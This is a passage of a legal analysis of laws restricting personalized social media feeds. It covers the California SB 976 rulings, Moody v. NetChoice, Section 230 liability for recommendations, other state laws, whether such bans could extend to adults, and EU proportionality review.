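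Clay Calvert (2026), a media law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, makes a similar point about California in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*. He argues that feeds blend value judgments with predictions. On the other side, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that *Moody* treats curation as expressive only when it enforces a platform's own rules about content. McBrien wrote for the privacy group EPIC, and Davila quoted EPIC's brief in the California case.

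Hinkle asked whether the feed as a whole is expressive, while Davila asked whether the part that the state regulates is. The laws before them also differ, since Florida's interferes with moderation and California's removes one input, the user's data. Hinkle's approach fits the word "solely" in Kagan's footnote better, because the big platforms' feeds plainly don't respond solely to behaviour. But the US Supreme Court also noted that an organization can be expressive in one function and not in another. Its example was a law school, which expresses something in its classes but not when it hosts recruiters, though teaching and hosting recruiters are much easier to separate than two stages of the same software.

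California could still win if the Ninth Circuit sided with the companies on this point. Nelson has rejected the argument that SB 976 as a whole singles out particular content, so the feed rules would probably face intermediate scrutiny, which the private-account rule passed. The state would then have to defend its claims about harm, and the lack of experiments testing chronological feeds on teenagers would help the companies. However, Nelson upheld the private-account rule because it logically served the state's aim, without asking for an experiment.

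### Section 230

Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, raises the same question in lawsuits over injuries. The law arguably covers a recommendation that just presents someone else's video, but a platform may be liable for a recommendation that is its own expression. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the platform's own expression. It let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. Other appeals courts have held that Section 230 does cover recommendations.

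Companies thus want the feed to count as their own speech when a state regulates it and as other people's speech when a family sues. These positions are awkward to hold together, but less contradictory than they sound. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, though the letters are someone else's words, and Congress may protect a platform that makes such choices. A platform that lost in California because its feed is a "dumb pipe" might be able to use that description to defend itself in an injury case.

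Plaintiffs can try to avoid the problem by suing over design features such as infinite scroll instead of particular posts, as in the Los Angeles case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in the federal addiction lawsuits. It held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company may therefore have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before it can win on Section 230.

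### Other state laws

California's is one of several approaches that states have tried.

| Law | Users it covers | What it restricts | May a parent allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Under 18 | Personalized "addictive" feeds, and notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes |
| California, SB 976 (2024) | Under 18 | Personalized feeds | Yes |
| California, AB 1709 (2026) | Under 16 | "Addictive features", including recommended content and autoplay | No |
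| Arkansas | Users generally | Algorithms and designs that could "cause" certain harms | Not applicable |

New York's law works much like SB 976. The state attorney general writes the detailed rules and enforces them, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newer law on 10 September 2026 (MediaPost, *Newsom Signs Ban On 'Addictive' Social Media Features*, 2026). It is stricter because it forbids the features outright (MediaPost, *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features*, 2026). It has no parental consent exception, which could matter in court. SB 976's restriction is easier to justify because a family that disagrees with the state can opt out.

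The Arkansas law targets results instead of features. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026), it would prohibit algorithms or designs that could lead someone to suicide, drug purchases, an eating disorder or addiction to the platforms. NetChoice was still challenging the law in October 2026. A platform can tell whether it uses someone's viewing history, but it can't know in advance which video will contribute to an eating disorder. To protect itself, it would probably suppress anything about food or weight, including videos that help people recover.

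Arkansas's law may also be too vague. Judge Nelson found California's SB 976 clear enough because it defines an addictive feed without relying on the word "addictive", but he remarked that a bare ban on addictive algorithms might not be. Arkansas's law is much closer to a bare ban. Legislators who want a law to survive a court challenge would do better to specify the features it restricts.

### Could the reasoning extend to adults?

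A general ban would have to cover adults. Davila's main argument, that a personalized feed expresses nothing, and his answer about searching would both apply to them too. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, describes the ruling as a template for other states, and a state could in principle use it to write a law for everyone.

If the Ninth Circuit decides that feeds are expressive, it will matter whether the users are children or adults. States have more room to protect children from their own choices than to protect adults from theirs. Calvert stresses that minors also have substantial free-speech rights, but SB 976 allows parents to consent to lifting the restriction. A ban for adults would have no such exception, and it would override people who know what a ranked feed does and want one. Turning the feature off by default would let adults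 consent for themselves.

The level of scrutiny would matter even more for adults. Under strict scrutiny, a company could defeat a ban by pointing to a milder measure that would serve the state's aim, and Nelson accepted voluntary filters and education as alternatives to hiding like counts. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state wouldn't have to choose the mildest measure, but it would still have to explain why a ban isn't much broader than necessary when a default setting might help the people who want help. The political argument would make individual consent less relevant, but *Moody* is an obstacle to it.

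One legal advantage of a rule that covers users of all ages is that it needs no age checks. The Nelson opinion postponed ruling on NetChoice's objection to California's age checks because the state hadn't yet written the rules for them.

For adults, a requirement to split feeds into pages looks the most defensible under current law, and a rule that ranking be off by default looks plausible. A complete ban on ranked feeds for adults would probably survive only if higher courts accept something close to Judge Davila's reasoning that a feed that merely reflects a user's behavior may not be protected speech.

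### Proportionality in Europe

European judges put less weight on whether a feed counts as speech. EU law protects both free expression and the freedom to run a business, and governments may limit either if the limit is proportionate. A court asks whether a rule serves a legitimate aim, whether it would work, whether a less restrictive rule would work as well, and whether the benefits justify the restriction. A platform could therefore lose even if it persuaded the court that its ranking is expression. The same test applies to the Commission's demands that TikTok and Meta change their feeds.

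A law meant to protect children can fail constitutional review in Europe too. In July 2026 the French parliament passed a ban on social media for under-15s, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, blocked it. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* ("The EU closes in on algorithmic addiction") reports that the Council found problems with free expression, privacy and the law's method of checking ages, and that the ban needs revision (张, 2026).

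The French law would have kept children off the services, so they could neither post nor read. A rule about feeds restricts much less, since a 14-year-old could still follow her friends, search and publish her own videos. The objection to age checks would still apply to a feed rule that covered only minors.

The evidence on off switches also matters to proportionality. A platform fighting a ban on infinite scroll would argue that an off switch is less restrictive and works as well. A regulator could answer that very few people use optional controls hidden in a menu. That answer wouldn't work against a rule that infinite scroll be off by default. If most people left it off, the rule would achieve nearly as much as a ban, and a court could reasonably find the ban unnecessary.
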